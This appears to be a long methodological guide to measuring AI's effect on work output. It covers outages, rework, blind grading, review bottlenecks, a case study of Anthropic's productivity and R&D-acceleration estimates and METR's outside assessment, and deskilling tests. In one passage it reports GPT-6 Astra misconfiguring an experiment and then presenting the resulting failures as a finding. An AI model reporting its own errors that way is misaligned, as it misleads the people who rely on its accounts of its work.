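Hua anticipated the first objection and also tested outcomes with more room to improve. The share of pull requests merged within an hour started at about 75% and did not change, but the interval runs from −5.8 to +5.8 percentage points. The number of pull requests merged per week has no ceiling, and the data are compatible with a 10% gain, which would easily pay for a better model. That figure also comes from people who chose when to upgrade. The study is decent evidence that newer models did not greatly change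 how many pull requests developers merged. It doesn't rule out that they made the work faster or better, and it doesn't measure the value of having AI, because nearly everyone still had Opus 4.8.

A firm can do the same calculation before it analyses any event. If its support desk already solves 96% of problems, the firm should measure minutes per solved problem or repeat contacts instead.

### Events inside one organization

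*Outages* are useful for measuring AI's effect on short tasks. Suppose a server running the AI tool fails for three hours, and the support agents connected to it drop from their usual 2.4 chats an hour to 2.0, while agents on another server drop from 2.4 to 2.3. Subtracting the second drop from the first gives the immediate effect of losing the tool, which is −0.3 chats an hour. A policy office whose briefings take two weeks would learn nothing from the same outage, because staff would do something else until the tool came back. The firm should also check whether output jumps afterwards as people catch up on work they put off.

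*Licence shortages* allow a comparison if the firm gave out licences in order of application. If 400 people applied for 300 licences, the last 50 to get one and the first 50 to miss out were probably about equally keen. But with 50 people per group, and output that varies as much as in the earlier examples, the firm could reliably detect only gains of about 28% or more, or 20% or more if it also used records of each person's earlier output.

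*Withdrawn licences* are harder to use. In spring 2026, Microsoft told most of its engineers that they would lose Claude Code in about a month and should move to GitHub's equivalent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their analysis before this. With that much notice, people can rush to finish work before they lose the tool, and those who switch to another tool still have AI.

*Delayed regions* are often the best opportunity, particularly when the delay comes from a legal review or a works council and not from doubts about the staff. But one office can have a bad quarter for reasons unrelated to the tool. The firm can judge how serious this problem is from past quarters. If the gap between two offices has often moved by 4 points from one quarter to the next, the firm can't attribute a 3-point change to the tool.

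*Model upgrades* usually reach everyone at once, which leaves no control group, or go first to people who choose to switch. They are also small changes, so detecting their effects takes many developers. Hua calculates that detecting a 3-percentage-point change in the merge rate would take about 650 to 1,500 developers who switched. As with randomized upgrades, a firm will probably need to combine data from several upgrades.

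### Deciding whether an event is usable

1. *What determined the timing?* A crashed server or a shortage of trainers is fine. A manager who started with the most promising team is not.
2. *Did people know in advance?* If so, leave out the days just before and after the change, when they may have moved work around.
3. *Did AI use really change?* Check the records for both groups. When Italy banned ChatGPT, some developers may have got round the ban with software that hides a user's location, and others had never used it, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes.
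4. *Is there a comparison group that moved in parallel before?* Run the placebo date first. If the false effect is as large as the one the firm hopes to find, stop there.
5. *Did anything else change on the same day?* Look for holidays, price rises, reorganizations and other software updates.
6. *Did it last longer than the tasks take?* An interruption should cover many complete tasks from start to finish.
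7. *Could the outcome have moved enough to notice?* Multiply the room left for improvement by the change in use, and compare the result with 2.8 standard errors.

An event that fails the first or fourth test is not worth analysing, however much data there is. Failing the third test often just makes the estimate less precise. If an event fails the last test, the firm can sometimes fix the problem by choosing another outcome, provided it does so before looking at the results.

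## Checking quality as well as speed

A tool can make its users faster even if their organization loses time overall. An adviser who saves an hour on a letter may leave a mistake in it that takes a colleague three hours to correct next month. The letter may also take longer to check before it goes out. And if every adviser writes more letters, the people who approve them may fall behind, so letters wait or go out unread. Measures of speed usually miss these problems because they cover only the time until the first person finishes.

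| Hidden cost | What to measure | When to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The work is worse than it looks | Blind grades against a fixed standard | Soon after the author finishes |
| The customer's problem isn't solved | Repeat contacts about the same problem | Within minutes, and again after several days |
| Errors surface later | Defects and reversals | 30 and 90 days after completion |
| Checking moves to colleagues | Reviewers' hours, including corrections | Throughout |
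| Volume overwhelms reviewers | Waiting time, and the share of work nobody reviewed | Throughout |

### How rework uses up a gain

Take an office that closes 20% more cases with AI, while the share of cases that reopen rises from 5% to 12%. Each reopened case costs twice the original time. If a case took one hour before AI, a first attempt now takes 1 / 1.2 hours, and a reopened case takes another two hours with or without AI:

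time per case before = 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.10 hours

time per case with AI = 1 / 1.2 + 0.12 × 2 = 1.073 hours

net gain = 1.10 / 1.073 − 1 = 2.5%

The gain vanishes at the reopening rate *r* that brings the time per case back to 1.10 hours:

1 / 1.2 + 2*r* = 1.10, so *r* = 13.3%

This assumes that cases are as difficult as before, that a second attempt always resolves the case, that an hour of rework costs the same as any other hour, and that rework takes as long as it did before AI. If AI speeds up rework as much as it speeds up first attempts, the net gain is 6.5% and would fall to zero if 16% of cases were reopened.

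The result depends heavily on the cost of a reopened case, which few offices record.

| Cost of a reopened case | Net gain at 12% reopened | Reopening rate at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| The original time | +10.1% | 21.7% |
| Twice the original time | +2.5% | 13.3% |
| Three times the original time | −3.6% | 10.6% |

The easiest mistake is to count rework twice. The calculation assumes that the 20% gain applies only to first attempts and that rework takes extra hours. But if the same staff do the rework within the same hours, and the office counts a case each time someone closes it, the 20% already includes the time spent on rework. The office then only has to count each reopened case once. It now settles 120 / 1.12, or 107.1, separate cases in the time it used to take to settle 100 / 1.05, or 95.2, which is a gain of 12.5%.

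A sample of 1,000 cases would be too small to show whether there is a gain. The confidence interval around the 12% would run from about 10% to 14%, which includes the 13.3% at which the gain disappears. The office would need about 2,300 cases to exclude 13.3%, even if it knew every other number exactly.

### Grading work blind

A trial with 128 knowledge workers, reported in July 2026, found that AI raised efficiency on all three types of task tested but lowered quality on one, knowledge acquisition. A firm that only timed the tasks would have missed the drop in quality.

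Blind grading means that the graders don't know who used AI. An organization can do it as follows:

1. *Write the standard first,* as a list of points a grader can answer yes or no, such as "every figure matches its source". Mark the points that make the work unusable if it fails them.
2. *Sample the work at random as it left its author.* Grading only the approved version would credit the author with the reviewer's corrections. A second sample of approved work shows what reaches the customer.
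3. *Remove names, dates and traces of AI use,* and shuffle the pieces. Afterwards, ask graders to guess which ones involved AI. If they are right much more than half the time in an evenly split sample, the grading wasn't really blind.
4. *Give each piece to two graders.* If both pass 80% of the work, they would agree on 68% of pieces by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so 75% agreement means that the standard is too vague.
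5. *Mix some old pieces into each later round.* If graders mark last year's briefings lower than they did last year, they have become stricter, and a fall in the new grades may mean nothing.

Grading takes a lot of staff time, but small samples detect only large changes. With 100 pieces in each group, if the pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, the confidence interval for the drop is roughly 0 to 20 points.

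A study of AI at work can show little about the quality of the work unless someone grades it. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a 100-minute session in which twelve researchers in one organization carried out research tasks with AI. Nobody independently scored what the teams produced or the one draft that AI wrote alone. The pilot also had no group working without AI, so it could not separate problems caused by AI from those caused by time pressure. The paper recommends that later studies record verification time, collective review and independently assessed quality.

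### Testing AI against the standard for employees

Epoch AI gives AI models tasks from its own work and grades their output by the same standard it would apply to an employee's.

The method began with Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), in which a researcher tested AI on his own job. He picked three tasks that staff had already done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and judged the results by whether he would use them. One task was to write an article from data he supplied. He gave the model two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, and still thought it would be easier to rewrite the piece from scratch. Measuring only how fast the model produced its draft would have shown a large time saving.

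By October Epoch had expanded this to six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. As Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch still counted every task as failed, because it would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. In November it tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard, according to Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

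A score of 65% doesn't mean AI has done 65% of the job, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones, and one serious mistake can make the rest worthless. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A grader who checked only the layout, charts and clarity might have given that report high marks.

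Another organization could copy the method with about ten recurring tasks, including dull ones. The AI should get the same files and instructions as a new employee, and the person who normally approves the work should grade it. Mixing in recent work by staff would help keep the grading blind and show whether employees meet every point themselves. The organization can repeat the test whenever a major model comes out.

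Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A firm should keep a separate count of such tasks. If it drops every task that AI learns to do, the average score on its test may hardly rise even as AI takes over more of the work.

This kind of test shows whether staff can use a model's output as it is or have to repair it. It can't show how much faster staff work with AI, because the models do the tasks with little or no help. A model that fails all ten tasks may still save staff time if the repairs are quick.

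### Customers who come back

In the Alibaba experiment, access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% on average and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on the rate of repeat contacts within three days, which was 38% across all chats.

Ni and colleagues think the company's unchanged rules explain why repeat contacts didn't fall. The assistant could help an agent understand a refund request sooner and answer it more clearly, but the agent had no more authority to grant the refund. They argue that the better ratings are still a benefit, which a firm would miss if it counted only solved problems. That seems right, although customers rated only about 15% of chats. The assistant had almost no effect on how likely customers were to leave a rating, so the comparison between the groups is probably fair among those who left one.

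Among the top fifth of agents, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts within three days by 0.9 percentage points. The timing of those contacts may help explain why service got worse. For these agents, using the assistant in every chat instead of none raised repeat contacts within ten minutes by an estimated 3.5 percentage points. Contacts between ten minutes and three days later rose by only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the top agents took about 9% longer to reply when they used the assistant. They also seemed to spend more time in other customers' chats, though the evidence for this is weaker. Ni and colleagues suggest that these agents switched between customers more often and lost track of the conversations.

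A support desk should count repeat contacts that come within minutes separately from those that come days later. A quick return probably means the chat ended too soon, while a later one may mean the solution didn't work. The desk should match contacts by customer and problem across chat, phone and email, since an unhappy customer may try another channel. It should also survey a few customers who never came back, because some will have given up.

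A firm that splits staff by past performance should compare each group only with similar people in the control group, as Ni and colleagues did, because some top performers will just have had a lucky month.

### Defects after 30 and 90 days

Some errors take much longer to appear. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) summarizes research on programming with the AI agent in the code editor Cursor. People in that research finished tasks sooner at first, but the quality of the code fell, which slowed their later work. A trial that ended after the first few weeks would have recorded only the early gain in speed.

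The remedy is to group work by the month people finished it and follow each group for the same length of time. The figures below are for an imaginary software team.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes released in a month | 100 | 150 |
| Defects found within 30 days | 5 (5%) | 8 (5.3%) |
| Defects found within 90 days | 8 (8%) | 18 (12%) |

After 30 days, the team's quality seems unchanged. After 90 days, the defect rate is 50% higher and the number of defects has more than doubled. The team should report both figures, because whoever repairs the software has to deal with all 18 defects.

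A *reversal* happens when someone undoes finished work, for example by removing a code change, withdrawing a briefing or overturning a decision on appeal. Reversals are often easier to count than defects, because people may disagree about whether something is a fault but can usually agree that it was undone. Teams that use AI to try more ideas will also discard more of them, so the firm should count planned experiments separately.

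The number of defects found also depends on how hard people look for them. If a firm starts using AI to write code and to search for defects in the same month, the count may rise even though the code is no worse. The count can also fall because overworked reviewers miss more defects. It helps to record who found each defect and to track customer-reported defects separately.

With a 90-day wait, the last results of an eight-week trial arrive about 21 weeks after it starts. If the firm has to decide sooner, it could buy licences for a few months and make renewal depend on the 90-day figures.

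### When review becomes the bottleneck

In a hypothetical office, staff submit 90 documents a week and reviewers have time for 100. AI raises submissions to 115. Reviewers can still approve only 100, so finished output rises by 11% although staff write 28% more. The backlog grows by 15 documents a week, and after eight weeks 120 are waiting. If AI-assisted documents also take 20% longer to review, reviewers can handle only 83 a week, and the office finishes 7% fewer documents than before AI.

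Chen and Stratton found a similar pattern across 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, though they did not find a fall in output. They used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times.

| Outcome | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
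| Completed tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

They took completed tasks and projects from Jira, a program teams use to track work. A completed task there means the code is in use, so it is closer to what the firm wants than a pull request is. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%.

Review seems to have delayed the extra code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Chen and Stratton also considered whether teams were completing the same number of tasks but larger ones. They used a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no evidence that the average prediction had changed.

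These results are compatible with a gain of 5% or 10% in finished work, which could be worth far more than the tools cost. They don't show whether the completed tasks became more valuable. But a firm that assumed a 23% rise in pull requests meant 23% more software would probably greatly overestimate its gain.

To find out whether it has the same problem, a firm needs to know how many hours people spend on review. The time between opening and closing a pull request is a poor guide, because it includes nights, weekends and time in the queue. Reviewers could instead log their minutes for one week each month, including time spent correcting other people's work themselves. Adding these to the author's hours gives the total for each accepted piece:

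| Per accepted piece | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Author's time | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Reviewer's time | 1 hour | 1.75 hours |
| Total time | 5 hours | 4.75 hours |
| Cost at $60 an hour for authors and $120 for reviewers | $360 | $390 |

In this example, the author saves 25% of the time and the team saves 5%, but the cost rises by 8% because reviewers are paid twice as much.

A review queue may be short because reviewers are approving work after a glance or because people are skipping review. Skipping became more common at the company that He and colleagues studied when its pull requests multiplied. The firm should track the share of work that nobody reviewed alongside the waiting time. It also needs a separate test of whether reviewers still catch errors in the work they read.

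### From code written to software used

Even finished work may make little difference to customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the effect of AI coding tools from writing code to releasing software, as described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). They found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%. Developers who used AI started or worked on 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than those who didn't.

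If coding activity rises to 2.8 times its old level and releases rise to 1.3 times theirs, each release involves about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. This figure is rough because the 180% rise in coding activity is the top of the range. MIT Sloan attributes the gap between coding activity and releases to the human work that follows coding, which AI has sped up less. That fits Chen and Stratton's finding about review. But much of the gap already appears between coding activity and projects, so some of the extra activity may have been longer code or smaller steps towards the same result.

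The researchers also found more releases in popular app stores, but no corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes the same result as more new applications without a matching rise in total use. People have limited time for apps, so new ones may mostly take users from old ones. Some may also be very useful to a small number of people, which would barely change total downloads. The result is therefore weak evidence that the new software is bad, but good evidence that counting releases would overstate the growth in software use.

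An organization can count its work at each of several stages, both before and after the rollout. A policy office might count drafts, approved briefings and briefings that a minister used to make a decision. If drafts rise by 60%, approvals by 15% and use by 2%, the office should first find out why so many drafts go no further, and then ask whether ministers wanted more briefings.

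## A case: estimates of AI's effect inside Anthropic

Few organizations have had their use of AI measured in as many ways as Anthropic. Its staff have answered surveys, its researchers have counted merged code and followed individual employees over time, and outside evaluators have examined its internal data. Between 2025 and late 2026, estimates ranged from a gain of about 50% to a twelvefold speedup. They differ partly because the tools improved a great deal over that period and partly because the methods measured different things.

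### What staff reported

In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and analyzed about 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code. Respondents estimated that Claude had made them about 50% more productive. The transcripts could show what people used Claude for but couldn't confirm the 50% estimate, because they didn't include the same work done without AI.

Some of that gain came from the 27% of Claude-assisted work that staff would not otherwise have done. Suppose Claude helped with half of their output, and they counted all of this new work in the 50% gain. About 20 of every 150 units of output would then be new work (150 × 0.5 × 0.27). If that work was worth nothing, the gain would fall from 50% to about 30%.

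By spring 2026 the reported gains were much larger. According to Kwa, the median answer in a March survey was a fourfold rise in output. In April, Anthropic gave a fourfold figure in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched its experience of the model.

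Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company knew what staff had been asked. The AI safety group points out that "four times more productive" could mean at least three things:

- AI is as useful as doing everything four times as fast without it, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many equally skilled staff without it.
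- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The last of these is an uplift on new tasks. The technical workers in METR's survey also gave higher figures for speed than for value. Redwood's own low-confidence guess for the first meaning was about 1.55x. It suspected that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would also answer closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

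The highest figure comes from informal Slack polls in October, in which staff voted with emoji. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that, on average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The votes may not have been independent, since people on Slack can usually see their colleagues' emoji before adding their own.

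### A survey used to rule out a risk

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to help decide whether a model was dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there, and so was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on survey answers from 16 employees.

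METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, criticizes the survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability on offer was "<50%", so people who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as people who thought it was 45%.

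The survey's framing may also have lowered the answers. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out. A label above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

Five of the 16 people initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

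Following up only on the worrying answers biases the result towards reassurance, even without pressure. Suppose three people misread the question and overrate the model, while three others misread it and underrate it. Only the first three get a chance to correct themselves, so the result shifts towards underrating the model. A firm should follow up with everyone, or with people picked at random.

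METR also thought the survey asked too narrow a question. If AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously before AI replaced any researchers. METR recommended letting people give any percentage, surveying more of them, wording the questions neutrally and reporting how long each person had used the model.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied mainly on evidence other than the survey, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field. Anthropic had warned that it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous. METR was criticizing this survey, not the later fourfold figure, but that figure came from a short poll with unpublished questions and is open to some of the same objections.

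### How Anthropic interpreted its figures

Anthropic reported fourfold staff productivity, but wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. It wrote that the speedup was mainly in engineering, not research judgment. It estimated that doubling the pace through staff productivity would take a gain about ten times the one it observed.

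The distinction is sound. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a faster programmer doesn't make an experiment run any faster. Some progress also comes simply from using more computing power to train each model. Redwood Research accepts this but disputes the size of the effect. It guesses that progress in research methods depends on staff speed to the power of 0.55 and on computing power for experiments to the power of 0.45. It also guesses that better methods account for two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest. If staff become four times as fast and computing power grows as it would have anyway, then:

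overall pace = ⅔ × 4^0.55 + ⅓ = ⅔ × 2.14 + ⅓ = 1.76

Under this formula, a staff speedup of about 5.3x, not 40x, would double the pace of progress. A 40x speedup would make progress more than five times as fast, although Redwood doesn't trust the formula much beyond 30x. The two sides may have meant different things by "productivity."

Anthropic later studied its employees' output directly. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new AI tools. But other things changed in the same months. For example, sales per person could also have risen because more customers wanted Claude.

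By August, AI agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. That ratio is a poor measure of productivity because someone still has to deal with what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all of it.

### From merged code to research output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Anthropic also said it didn't reward people for the number of lines they wrote, which removes one reason to inflate the figure.

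In July, Kwa argued that even so, the figure probably meant that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation makes four assumptions:

1. New code is as useful per line as old code.
2. Researchers spent half their time coding before AI.
3. AI speeds up nothing except coding.
4. People divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

In the simplest version of the model, output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the working day. An eightfold increase in code, with half the day spent coding, therefore gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The third assumption is cautious, since the result would be 3.2 if AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast. The second assumption matters more. If coding took only a third of the day, the result would be 8^⅓, or 2, and with any smaller share it would fall below the claimed doubling.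 Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share.

The result depends surprisingly little on how easily researchers can substitute code for other work:

| Ease of substitution | Coding speedup needed to explain 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (elasticity 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Medium (1) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| High (3) | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

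If code is of little use without other work, people spend less time coding as coding gets faster. Producing eight times as much code then requires a huge speedup, but leaves plenty of time for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, people spend nearly all day coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel out when code output rises about eightfold, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence. The ease of substitution would matter more if output rose threefold or fiftyfold.

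Other people at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion. The first assumption is the easiest to dispute. If new code takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same thing, and half of what remains has no research value, then eight times as much code is 2.7 times as much useful code, and research output rises by a factor of only about 1.6. Kwa's own adjustment for wordy code, combined with a model in which AI speeds up important code less, gives 1.8x to 2.1x.

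Kwa replies that wordiness probably doesn't explain most of the rise, given its timing. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second, although the newer models didn't seem much wordier. This is a good argument about wordiness, but it doesn't show that the extra programs were useful. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. Anthropic could test it by sampling old and new code, then checking how many lines someone could delete without changing what the programs do, and how many programs anyone still uses.

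### How fast the models were improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

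The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR's main estimate is that the best scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

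Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The other developers also use AI in their research, so they can't serve as a control group. The assessment is essentially a before-and-after comparison that assumes the old trend would otherwise have continued.

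Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 1). The 80% is a judgment, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share.

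### Model progress is not staff productivity

Models could improve faster because a company hired more researchers, even if none of them became more productive. Staff could become much more productive at selling or building products without making the next model better. So METR's estimate of "about twice as fast" neither confirms nor refutes the fourfold figure from the staff poll.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of model progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

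1. *Better methods must carry the whole increase.* Suppose they used to provide two-thirds of progress, and growth in training compute provides the same amount as before. Methods must then improve (2 − ⅓) / ⅔ = 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. *Researchers also need computing power for experiments.* If this matters as much as their own work, the speedup in their work has to be the square of the speedup in methods, which is 4 to 9.
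3. *Good ideas get harder to find.* After months of faster progress, keeping up the pace takes even more work, so the speedup needed by now may be about 10x.

Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls, but says much higher or lower values are plausible. The match weakly supports either number.

Redwood's formula can also be reversed to estimate staff speed from model progress. The table uses an assumed 80% for AI's share of the acceleration in every case and omits Cotra's third step.

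| Pace of model progress | Pace due to AI alone | Staff speedup implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest estimate) | 1.08x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.32x | 2.0x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.72x | 3.8x |
| 2.9x (highest estimate) | 2.52x | 8.7x |

The implied speedup depends just as much on the formula. Redwood Research considers exponents for staff speed between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With the main estimate of 1.9x, those exponents give speedups from about 11.5x down to 2.8x. Kwa's result is at one end of that range and the Slack polls are just beyond the other, so we can't tell from METR's measurement which is more accurate. The measurement makes Redwood's guess of 1.55x look too low for October, since a 1.55x speedup would speed up progress by only about 18%, but Redwood made the guess about earlier models.

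### What outside assessors could see

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

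The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic was telling prospective investors by early November that it might be about to meet the threshold.

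METR could also include models that Anthropic had not released. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to about 1.9x, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). From the public models alone, someone could still have argued that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

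METR kept control of its conclusions and published a list of the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic could refuse requests for data, and that midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also noted that companies could deny it access in future if it criticized redactions.

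Anthropic had a stake in the answer because it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A firm that invites outside assessors should agree with them in advance on which data they will see, who can remove material and how they will tell readers what is missing.

| Method | Quantity measured | Result | Main weakness |
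|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, 2025 | Self-reported productivity | About +50% | Staff had to guess how work would have gone without AI |
| Staff poll in the Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | Self-reported productivity, not clearly defined | About 4x | Anthropic didn't publish the question |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | Self-reported speed at one's own work | About 12x | Informal votes |
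| Redwood Research's estimate | Speedup across all of a person's work | About 1.55x | A low-confidence guess from outside |
| Merged code, second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code per engineer per day | 8x | Counts volume, not value |
| Kwa's model | Research output per researcher | Probably over 2x | Depends on how useful the extra code is |
| Employee records (Wilmers and colleagues) | The same person's output over time | Rose with new AI tools | Other things changed in the same months |
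| Test scores (METR) | Pace of model progress on well-specified tasks | 1.9x; 1.1x to 2.9x depending on method | No control group, and tests may not reflect open-ended work |
| Expert judgment (METR) | AI's share of the acceleration | About 80% | Readers can't see much of the evidence |

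## Testing what staff can do without AI

Work done with an AI tool reflects what the person and the tool can do together, so it can improve while the person's own skill declines. If a lawyer gets worse at drafting and the tool improves by more, the firm sees only better drafts. Two people with the same output may also have learned different amounts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces, points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted code even if one uses AI in place of practice and the other uses it to practise better. Telling them apart requires looking at what each can do without AI.

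In a survey of American health workers covered by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. That worry is a good reason to test staff without AI, but a survey can't replace the test because people can't reliably tell whether they have lost skills.

### Three problems that need different tests

Experienced staff may lose a skill, and newcomers who have always worked with AI may never acquire it. Anyone who approves AI's work may lose the ability to catch its errors, even if they can still do the task by hand, because checking fluent text takes attention as well as knowledge.

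| Problem | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | A familiar task without AI, before the rollout and at intervals afterwards | Similar staff who didn't have the tool in the same period |
| Skill never acquired | A new task, without AI, of the kind people have been practising | People with equally long practice without AI |
| Missed errors | Finding errors planted in AI-written work | The same reviewers' earlier results, and reviewers who don't use the tool |

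A before-and-after test is of little use for newcomers, because nearly everyone improves in a new job. If a trainee who uses AI improves from 40 to 55 but would have reached 70 without it, the test shows the 15-point gain but not the 15-point shortfall.

### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors there. Once AI was introduced, the date of each examination determined at random whether the doctor used it, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it. In the three months before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards,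 they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so we can't separate the effect of using AI from other changes between the two periods. The patients may have been different. Doctors also carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so they may have been more rushed or tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Since AI was supposed to raise the rate, something other than the doctors' skill had probably changed too. They may still have lost some skill, but we can't tell from the study how much.

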